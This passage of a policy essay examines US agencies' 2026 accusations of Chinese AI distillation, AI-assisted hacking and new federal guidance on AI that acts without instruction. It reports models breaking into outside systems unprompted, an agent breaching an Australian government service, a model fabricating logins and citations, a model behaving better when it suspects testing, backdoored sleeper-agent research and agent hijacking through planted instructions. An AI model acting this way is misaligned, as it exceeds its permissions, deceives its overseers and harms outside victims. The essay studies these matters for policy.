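The claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work is harder to check. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small number of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems or follow instructions. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how well the Chinese models perform without the distilled data, which they can't infer from the number of tokens.

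None of these problems shows that the six companies are innocent. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train on the output of American models. But the errors are a reason to treat the details in this advisory with more caution than those in the Volt Typhoon advisories, which several companies helped check.

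### How much distillation explains

The day after the advisory, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's AI progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Reuters reported that in July talks with American officials, however, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The two replies can be consistent, since a company can use a common technique and still develop most of its technology itself. But the July defense is more believable than a general denial, given the documents Reuters found.

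Distillation is standard practice, but that is only a partial answer to the accusations, because using false identities to get around a ban on access is not standard. Some Americans also doubt that their own industry is in a position to complain. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella pointed out the irony of the accusations, given that Anthropic trained its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organizations over their training data. This weakens the companies' moral case, but it does not settle whether copying their models harms national security.

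Industry observers also disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, is closer to the second view. It cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation "may partly explain" how Chinese developers come close to American performance with much less computing power. It also reports that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, compared with China's 14 percent or so, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

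A persistent gap could arise because Chinese companies mainly copy, since nobody can distill a model before it exists, or because they do original work with fewer chips. Bessent drew a stronger conclusion on the day of the advisory: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he is right, Chinese companies can narrow the American lead but can't take it, which is somewhat at odds with the agencies' alarm about American leadership. But he may be wrong, because a company that catches up through distillation can then improve its model with its own research.

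### The case for treating it as security

The agencies could make a stronger case than the one in their summary. Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one example, which SiliconANGLE attributes to Reuters, a cyberwarfare unit of the Chinese military distilled GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model. A security agency has good reason to care if a foreign military improves its hacking or weapons this way, just as it would if someone stole a missile design.

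The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow its military use of AI. Reuters reports that distillation could also undercut those restrictions, because developers who draw on the abilities of American models need fewer chips of their own. If the distilled copies lack safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum fears, anyone who downloads them may get help that the original would have refused. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* makes a similar point and argues that military and police uses are the most important reason to object to distillation.

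This is a convincing reason for some government involvement, and it concerns harm to people rather than to a lead in AI. But it applies much better to a military laboratory than to Alibaba's use of distilled data for customer service conversations, which the agencies also listed. The agencies treated all six companies' campaigns as one threat, which makes the threat look larger and makes it harder to see which copying is dangerous.

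### Hackers who use AI

China also comes up in warnings about AI when hackers linked to it use AI models to break into networks. Anthropic described such a case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected the operation that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a few.

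Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. The hackers had misled the model about the purpose of the work. They also had to check its claims, because it sometimes reported logins that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

The harm here is a break-in, which clearly falls within CISA's job, unlike lost market leadership. However, the evidence is thinner than for Volt Typhoon. Outside specialists complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces they would need to confirm its account, and readers have to rely on the company for how much the AI did and who was behind the break-in.

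AI companies have to detect this kind of misuse whether or not China is responsible, because criminals can mislead a model as easily as spies can. A hacker later used an AI model to break into the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The case is mostly about misuse rather than misalignment, because the hackers chose the targets and the aims. The invented logins, however, were a fault in the model, and would have been one even if an honest security tester had been using it.

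The ARTEX case, the suspected intrusions at US federal agencies that came to light in December 2026, calls for more caution because the link to China is only suspected. Evidence that the hackers used AI would not identify them, and investigators may be able to identify them without establishing whether they used AI. The affected agencies don't have to wait for either answer before they shut an intruder out, but the government should not make a public accusation or impose sanctions until it can say who was responsible and how confident it is.

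## AI that acts without instruction reaches the same agencies

Warnings about China do not appear to have crowded out concern about misaligned AI, since the agencies that issue them have also published guidance on AI that misbehaves on its own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers disclosed that models they were testing had reached external computer systems without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA responded on October 16 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that covers actions nobody instructed an AI to take and excludes those that an adversary directed.

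CISA and the NSA joined the FBI in accusing six Chinese AI companies. Five weeks later, they issued guidance with the Commerce Department's recently renamed center for testing AI models, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agencies treated the AI itself as the source of harm, fearing that it would break its operator's rules or escape human oversight. They asked the companies that train and test such systems to prepare for incidents, and to tell the government and anyone affected when one happens. Neither the advice nor its definition of an incident refers to a country. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called the document the government's most detailed guidance of its kind.

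This is the best evidence so far against the premise that the China message displaces concern about misalignment. Its strength depends on what kind of danger the agencies recognized and why.

### Compromise and misalignment

Security agencies are used to asking who broke in, but *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why there is sometimes no intruder to find. A compromised AI system is one that an adversary has tampered with or tricked, but misalignment can arise from a system's own training "without any adversary involved".

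The paper's simplest example is an AI agent trained to reach a coin in an obstacle course. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand edge. An investigator looking for a culprit would find only that the training had never separated going right from getting the coin.

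CNAS also distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Unreliable systems usually make fewer errors as they become more capable, but a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding them. Testing may also miss the fault, because the wrong objective can produce the right behavior until conditions change.

Many of the same tools help against both compromise and misalignment, according to CNAS, and a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. A company that notices its AI agent behaving strangely and stops it limits the damage, whether the cause was a foreign spy or a flaw in training.

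The company's next step depends on the cause. If a spy tampered with the agent, the company can shut the spy out and restore a clean version, and the government can accuse or sanction someone. If training produced the behavior, there may be no clean version to restore and nobody to accuse, so the developer has to work out what the model learned and train it differently. CNAS warns that careless retraining can make matters worse, because a model penalized for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning may stop revealing them.

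It can be difficult to tell whether a saboteur or a company's own training process caused a model's harmful behavior. CNAS cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave harmfully only when a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. The researchers knew the cause because they had planted the behavior themselves, but a company that found similar behavior in its own model might not.

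In the October guidance, the agencies count a deliberately planted backdoor as an instruction. Their main definition therefore excludes harmful behavior that a saboteur planted but includes identical behavior that emerged from training. A company that wants to apply the definition has to rule out sabotage, even though the definition doesn't require an adversary.

### What legislators asked for

Three days before the guidance appeared, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the summer's incidents. They said companies and researchers were by then examining "tens of thousands" of them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. Rounds chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, where one might expect foreign hackers to be the main concern.

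CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that the senators wanted the Commerce Department's center to lead work on measurable safety standards, including standards for the places where developers train and test their models. They also wanted the center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test advanced models independently. The tests would check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they break rules on their own. Universities and qualified private evaluators would take part.

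Federal testing was voluntary at the time, and outside evaluators worked on terms the developers set. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in September that METR had investigated one of the summer incidents at OpenAI's invitation. Its researchers could publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restricted what else they could discuss.

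Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed that a federal board conduct such investigations instead of the companies. CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) describes the proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. It would not assign legal fault.

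Fixed terms and Senate confirmation might protect Markey's board from the kind of dismissal that ended the Cyber Safety Review Board's work on Salt Typhoon. The ban on assigning fault could make companies more willing to talk, but someone else would then have to decide whether they had been careless. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a later review board bill, this time with support from both parties.

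Others argued for independent oversight outside Congress. Richards and Arrington (2026) did so in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, published in Just Security, and wrote that people now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than as commercial software. That description would fit just as well in an argument for beating China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in asking Senate leaders to make standards and independent audits mandatory. The groups called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward, but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

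Some legislators wanted more than investigation. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That authority would be far stronger than any CISA has over a power company or a telephone carrier.

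The liability bill addresses a gap in existing law. At a House hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, said that before writing new rules he wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) points to one such place. Congress wrote the main federal hacking law with human hackers in mind, and it punishes people who intend to get into a computer without permission. The law fits poorly in many of the reported cases, where software broke in without anyone asking it to.

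These are still proposals, but they show that concern about AI acting without instruction grew in the same months that officials were accusing Chinese companies. Members of both parties shared this concern. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that when House members founded the caucus on November 19, seven of its 26 members were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus's announcement cited the summer incidents and warned of "loss of control over advanced systems". Attention to China did not visibly crowd out attention to misalignment in Congress that autumn.

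### Whether ordinary security is enough

Many security specialists think the right response to the incidents is to apply existing security knowledge better. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the hacks seriously but complained that people were using cybersecurity "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matthew Hartman, the former CISA official who had commented on CI Fortify, said companies could do much more to supervise and constrain their AI agents. He conceded that this would sacrifice some capability and speed, and called such trade-offs "a familiar cybersecurity challenge".

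Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the takeover would work, last or escape the police. Threats can be inflated even when there is no foreign enemy, and Martin's complaint is much like the one Sean Lawson made about visions of cyber catastrophe.

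The specialists are right that the incidents took place in tests the companies had set up themselves. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, told the December hearing that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people had designed the tests, set the objectives and supervised the work. CyberScoop reports that METR, like Chilson, attributed the incidents partly to companies deliberately loosening their own safeguards during testing. Better-run tests would probably have prevented some of the incidents, whatever the models had learned.

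Yet security teams mostly look for intruders, and misalignment can arise without one. Volt Typhoon's hackers pose as employees, but a misaligned agent belongs to the company and is working on a task the company gave it, which in one respect makes it harder to detect.

A security team that relies on tests for misalignment could end up trusting a model that behaves well mainly when it suspects it is being tested. CNAS reports that on some of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers inhibited the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often.

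CNAS and the security specialists disagree less than their language suggests. CNAS recommends that national security agencies run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, to test whether their safeguards would catch it. A security professional would recognize this as planning for an untrustworthy employee. Such planning can limit the damage even if no one knows the model's goals, but it doesn't make the model more trustworthy.

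That limitation will matter more as companies give AI more responsibility. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's most capable models could not escape and survive on their own, because they need enormously expensive machines that essentially exist only in data centers. Even if he is right, a model can do harm without leaving the data center. CNAS points out that AI systems increasingly help to train and evaluate their successors. A misaligned system could pass its faults on to the next model without setting off an alarm.

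### Why the concern got through

The simplest explanation is that the incidents had victims outside the companies and each looked much like the break-ins that CISA and the NSA deal with every day. The agencies did not need a theory of misalignment to see that one computer had accessed another without permission. The senators in their letter and the House caucus in its announcement both gave the incidents as a reason to act.

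But government work on the problem had begun earlier. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", also told agencies to prepare for AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, quotes the plan's instruction to limit the effects on critical services "if systems fail". At the workshop, held before the summer disclosures, more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

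The workshop also shows that officials and developers were already in contact. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of slides from that day, described an ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. When the incidents became public, the agencies already had contacts and a list of unsolved problems. They published the October guidance more than two weeks before NIST announced the workshop's report, which suggests that the incidents sped up work already under way.

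The agencies' vocabulary probably helped as well. Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or computer systems without lawful authority, or that violates the law or security policies. The definition mentions no attacker. In the October guidance, the agencies only had to add that the AI can be the source of an incident, whereas a computer or its data had always been the target. They could then apply their existing routine for break-ins, from preparation through recovery to reporting.

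Working relationships and an official definition seem to have made the guidance possible, and the incidents made it urgent. How long the concern lasts will depend partly on which mattered more. Attention to Salt Typhoon faded within about a year, and attention to misbehaving AI could fade the same way if visible incidents stop. The relationships and the definition may last longer.

CISA might still have done more about misalignment if it had devoted less effort to the Chinese Typhoon hacking groups, but nobody can observe what it would have done. Its part in the new work also looks modest. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported on October 5 that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project. The workshop was NIST's, so CISA may have lent its name and expertise to an effort that others led. CISA's staff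 losses could explain a modest role just as well as its focus on China could.

### Misalignment without an incident

The agencies' definition of loss of control requires significant actions that compromise an operator's rules or controls, which probably excludes much of what worries alignment researchers. CNAS reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes knowingly made up facts and citations. If a lawyer relied on an invented case, the client would suffer, but the developer would be unlikely to report a loss of control. The agencies also ask companies to look at near misses, but only those with a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

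NSA (2026) made the category sound even narrower by describing these incidents in its press release as actions "with real-world impacts", although the guidance also covers actions that affect nobody outside the company. Someone who read only the release might ignore an agent that broke the rules solely within its developer's systems, even though that incident could be the best early warning the developer gets.

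A misaligned model causes no incident to report if it has not yet met conditions in which its aims diverge from its developer's. Finding such a model takes research into what models learn, as well as good incident response. CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department's center make alignment a focus and that federal research agencies fund work that commercial developers are likely to neglect.

Attention also quickly returned to attackers. In a second letter, dated November 17 and posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Cantwell and Rounds said the fundamental problem was that AI helps attackers exploit software faster than organizations can respond. They asked that CISA help spread defensive AI tools across critical infrastructure. They listed four recent causes for alarm, including a security test in which researchers at the AI company Cohere saw Qwen, a Chinese-developed model,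 attempt an unauthorized connection to a server in China.

The senators acknowledged that the test did not establish "deliberate malicious behavior". An uninstructed connection could come from a fault in the model or its software, or someone could have added it deliberately. In November the senators presented the Chinese model's behavior as a concern about foreign-developed AI, although in October they had presented similar behavior by American models as a reason for safety standards and independent testing. There may be good reasons to be more suspicious of a connection to China, but the developer's nationality shaped the senators' description before anyone had established the cause. This is only one item in one letter, from senators who had already asked for tests of rule-breaking AI.

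### Voluntary guidance and public accusation

CISA and its partners asked American companies to take voluntary steps in both the September advisory and the October guidance. But in September they also accused six companies by name, after the Treasury Secretary had threatened sanctions. In October they addressed a whole industry. The NSA did no more in its release than "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices, and an American developer that ignores them may never hear from CISA about it.

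OpenAI learned in August that its agents had breached an Australian government service in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. The October guidance asks developers to coordinate with those affected and to notify the government, but it is voluntary and cannot force a company to do so promptly.

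American agencies can embarrass Moonshot or DeepSeek by accusing them publicly, but they can't inspect either company's records. American courts and Congress do have authority over American developers. Chilson, who prefers existing law to new regulation, said the law can hold the operators of AI systems responsible if they fail to take "reasonable care". A court deciding what care was reasonable might look at the October practices, which could give this voluntary advice some force. House Democrats have also promised to investigate AI companies after they take control in January, which would give those companies a reason to show that they had followed the government's advice.

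## Using the China threat to win support for AI safety

People who worry about misaligned AI could also try to use the fear of China to win support. A group that wants a law requiring safety tests for new models might get further with a senator by talking about Chinese hackers than by explaining how training can produce a misaligned model. It might also gain allies at CISA and the NSA. The danger is that others will use the same fear to argue for building AI faster and testing it less.

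### From fear of China to safer AI

The case for this approach is that China gets attention in Washington, and that attention brings money and access, which can make AI safer as well as harder to steal or attack.

There is good evidence that the China threat gets attention in Washington. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) cites a count in which members of Congress introduced six times as many bills about China in 2021 as in 2013. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But this attention doesn't imply agreement about the threat. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts in December 2022 and found only weak evidence of a consensus, though its questions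 concerned Chinese infrastructure projects abroad, not AI.

The premise about money also has historical precedent. Rosenberg, a former White House official, uses "threat politics" to mean winning people over by appealing to their fear of a danger. The term covers both knowing exaggeration and "threat emphasis," in which the speaker sincerely believes the danger is as large as they say. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, the Eisenhower administration got a large education bill through Congress by calling it the National Defense Education Act. In 2018, Representative Ted Yoho, who had run for Congress to get rid of foreign aid, backed a new agency for investment in poor countries because it would compete with China. He said he didn't mind if others supported it for humanitarian reasons.

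A coalition for AI safety could work the same way. One senator might vote to fund tests of AI models because Chinese spies could tamper with the models, and another because the models could deceive their developers. The same laboratory could do both kinds of test.

The premise that the money will make AI safer is the weakest, because the China threat helps most with goals that are obviously connected to China. Rosenberg gives a Cold War example. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end school segregation, partly because racial discrimination gave the Soviet Union material for propaganda. That argument helped defeat legal segregation, but some historians think it hurt the civil rights movement's economic goals, which opponents could portray as close to communism. An AI safety group could have a similar problem if Congress paid to search Chinese models for hidden back doors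 but not to find out why an American model invents facts.

Rosenberg also compares China with climate change, which, like misalignment, has no single enemy. Decades of alarming climate messages have not produced laws to match, partly because the causes are complicated and the problem is so large that people give up. Describing climate change as a security threat did win some Republican votes. In 2017 the Republican-controlled House kept a requirement for the Pentagon to report on which military bases it would affect. That was a small result, and Rosenberg warns that the security argument could crowd out work on other problems, such as the effects of extreme heat on workers. AI safety has not divided the parties as sharply as climate change has, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a security argument is more likely to win a study of AI in weapons than a general rule about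 testing.

### The Chinese AI threat in *Red Lines*

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026) shows what safety advocates might gain and lose by using the China threat to win support. Remler works at CNAS, which also published *Off Target*, the paper on misalignment. *Red Lines* describes seven Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, and argues that no Chinese company can refuse the Communist Party's demands. Remler wants CISA to issue advisories about Chinese AI systems, the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each system within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to set up a classified testing program.

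Some of this would help with misalignment. A government laboratory that can assess a Chinese model in 72 hours can also assess an American one. Remler also criticizes the idea of an AI race and would rather measure what Chinese systems can do than how far they trail American ones. Measuring capabilities is a better basis for safety policy, since a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous whichever country is ahead.

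Remler reports that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure matches a result that CAISI, the US government's testing center, published in September 2025. To test whether an attacker could hijack the agents, CAISI planted the instructions in material they were reading. The weakness would need fixing even if an American company had built the model.

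But Remler also complains that Western AI specialists have a "fixation on U.S. frontier systems" that inflates the risks of technology "built under the rule of law". Remler is explicitly asking for attention to move from American models to Chinese ones. The rule of law did not keep OpenAI's agents out of an Australian government service, although Remler wrote before that case was public. A safety group that adopted this part of the argument would give up much of what it wanted to say.

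### What the critics know and what they infer

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argues that people can bring about a military takeover of AI policy by predicting one. Leicht uses "securitization" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilians and companies to the national security agencies. If several prominent essays predict such a shift, for example, a think tank that wants to stay relevant might rewrite its proposals in the language of security. Other organizations then take this as further evidence of the trend, and soon few people are asking whether the shift is a good idea.

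Leicht was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), whose three authors included the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which had just won a defense contract. Leicht's account of people's motives is guesswork, including the suggestion that safety advocates talk about security because Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might agree to regulate a strategic one. This is plausible, but Leicht quotes no advocate who admits to it.

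Leicht's objection about secrecy is his most relevant to misalignment. If the government classifies information about what AI models can do, outside experts can't check its claims, and the public can't weigh the risks. Remler's classified testing program would have this drawback. METR researchers were able to publish some of what they learned about an incident at OpenAI, but might have published nothing if the work had been secret.

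Leicht also argued that the US government was not yet treating AI as a military technology, but that evidence is now out of date. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The government used a national security power to restrain an American developer, so securitization does not always speed up AI development.

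Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, deals with the opposite danger, that fear of China will remove restraints. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. It makes sense only if three things are true:

- Moving faster gives a country a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers down significantly.
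- The lead is worth more to national security than the rules would have been.

Abiri disputes all three, arguing, for example, that a lead is hard to keep because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But Chinese models may score almost as well as American ones on a test and still be months behind.

The rhetoric is the best-documented part of Abiri's case. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could "undermine" national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Abiri infers that such arguments are nearly irresistible, but they failed in the Senate in 2025. The House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

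In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a US-Chinese race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He thinks the real race is mostly among American companies. A Transformer article based on a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors points out that China's main plan for AI does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a national project to build such a system would probably require.

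Those facts show what Beijing has announced and visibly done, but outsiders can only infer its leaders' intentions. Abiri draws a different conclusion from other public evidence, and sees a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in China too. Abiri cites President Xi Jinping's 2018 instruction to officials to seize "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and his government's 2023 decision to drop a proposed licensing requirement for chatbots and similar products, but concedes that scholars have to guess at the government's reasons.

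Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI safety organizations help justify putting unreliable AI into weapons and infrastructure by invoking an arms race. For comparison, they cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked out how to set safety limits for nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought that elected officials and the public, not engineers, should decide how much risk was acceptable.

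The United States developed its nuclear safety limits during the Cold War, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's view that an arms race is no excuse for lax standards. But it also suggests that a government can fear an enemy and still insist on safe technology. Khlaaf and Myers West show how safety organizations talk, and infer that this talk lowers the standards officials apply.

### Did the race argument change the outcome?

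The China argument was prominent in the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models before release. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes broad opposition from the technology industry, even though the bill covered only a narrow class of models.

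Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection, which had little to do with China, was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were. Responsible Statecraft reports that opponents also relied widely on economic arguments, and that national security arguments seem to work better in Washington than in the states. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The rivalry with China was as intense as before, so it did not make regulation impossible, though it may have helped weaken the second law.

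*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses frequently linked unrestricted AI development to American values and to competition between countries, and several senators then made the same link. This suggests that the argument spreads from companies to legislators, though some of those senators may have already agreed with it.

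The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers and discourages states from passing their own AI laws. Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the plan and cited the rivalry in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

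The order of events suggests that the race was not the original reason for deregulation. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so he can hardly have been reacting to the shock the model caused. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. Besides its instructions on AI failures, the plan supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so some safety measures survived the emphasis on winning.

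Trump's decision to delay a safety measure in May 2026 is better evidence that the race argument can change policy. He had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. The Associated Press's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) quotes his reason, which was that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that the order would have set up a voluntary system for companies to show new models to the government before releasing them. The delay was short, however. According to Lawfare, an order in June called for a voluntary system of this kind.

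The renaming of two government institutes is a weaker case. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess foreign adversaries' AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to excessive regulation.

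The American center's new duties included work on China, but the British government emphasized criminals and weapons. The word "safety" had also become tied to political arguments over what chatbots may say, which could explain both name changes. Under their new names, the British institute launched a funding program for alignment research in July 2025, and the American center helped write the October 2026 guidance on AI that acts without instruction. This is some evidence that researchers can keep working on misalignment under a security label.

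Export controls show most clearly that the same threat can justify opposite policies. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow the country's progress. According to Transformer, the officials behind the policy included Ben Buchanan, the author of *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. The Trump administration later moved to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China if the companies gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. David Sacks argued that America would win the race if the world ran on American technology.

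Business leaders divided along similar lines. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's Lisa Su agreed that the most advanced chips should stay restricted but saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and AMD sells chips, so each leader used the rivalry to support a policy that also suited their company.

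The China threat probably helped cause the original chip controls, because without it the US would have had little reason to keep chips from China in particular. But the threat did not settle whether selling chips would strengthen or weaken the American position, and officials decided that based on what they already believed about AI and trade. A safety group that gets a policy adopted because of China should expect the next administration to reverse it and also give China as the reason.

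### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Critics of the race argument also say that it blocks cooperation on safety. They could point to the spring of 2026, when allies of the technology industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the "existential threat" from AI with two Chinese scholars (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). Suspicion of Chinese influence has some basis. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report on covert operations from China that targeted American arguments about AI. But those operations are not evidence against scholars who speak openly at a public event.

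By mid-May, Trump's own delegation was discussing AI guardrails in Beijing. The two governments had held one round of official AI talks in 2024 and had not formally discussed AI risks since, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, called skepticism about such talks justified but supported trying again, because people could misuse a powerful model from either country to cause harm anywhere.

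*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the first aim of the talks was to keep the most powerful AI models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026) says that China's foreign ministry confirmed, five days after the summit began, that the leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI.

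The contacts continued after the September advisory against six Chinese AI companies. Eight days after the agencies published it, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with China that weekend. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

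The agenda also grew to include dangers that can arise without an attacker. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Each side would also be able to warn the other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This extends a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

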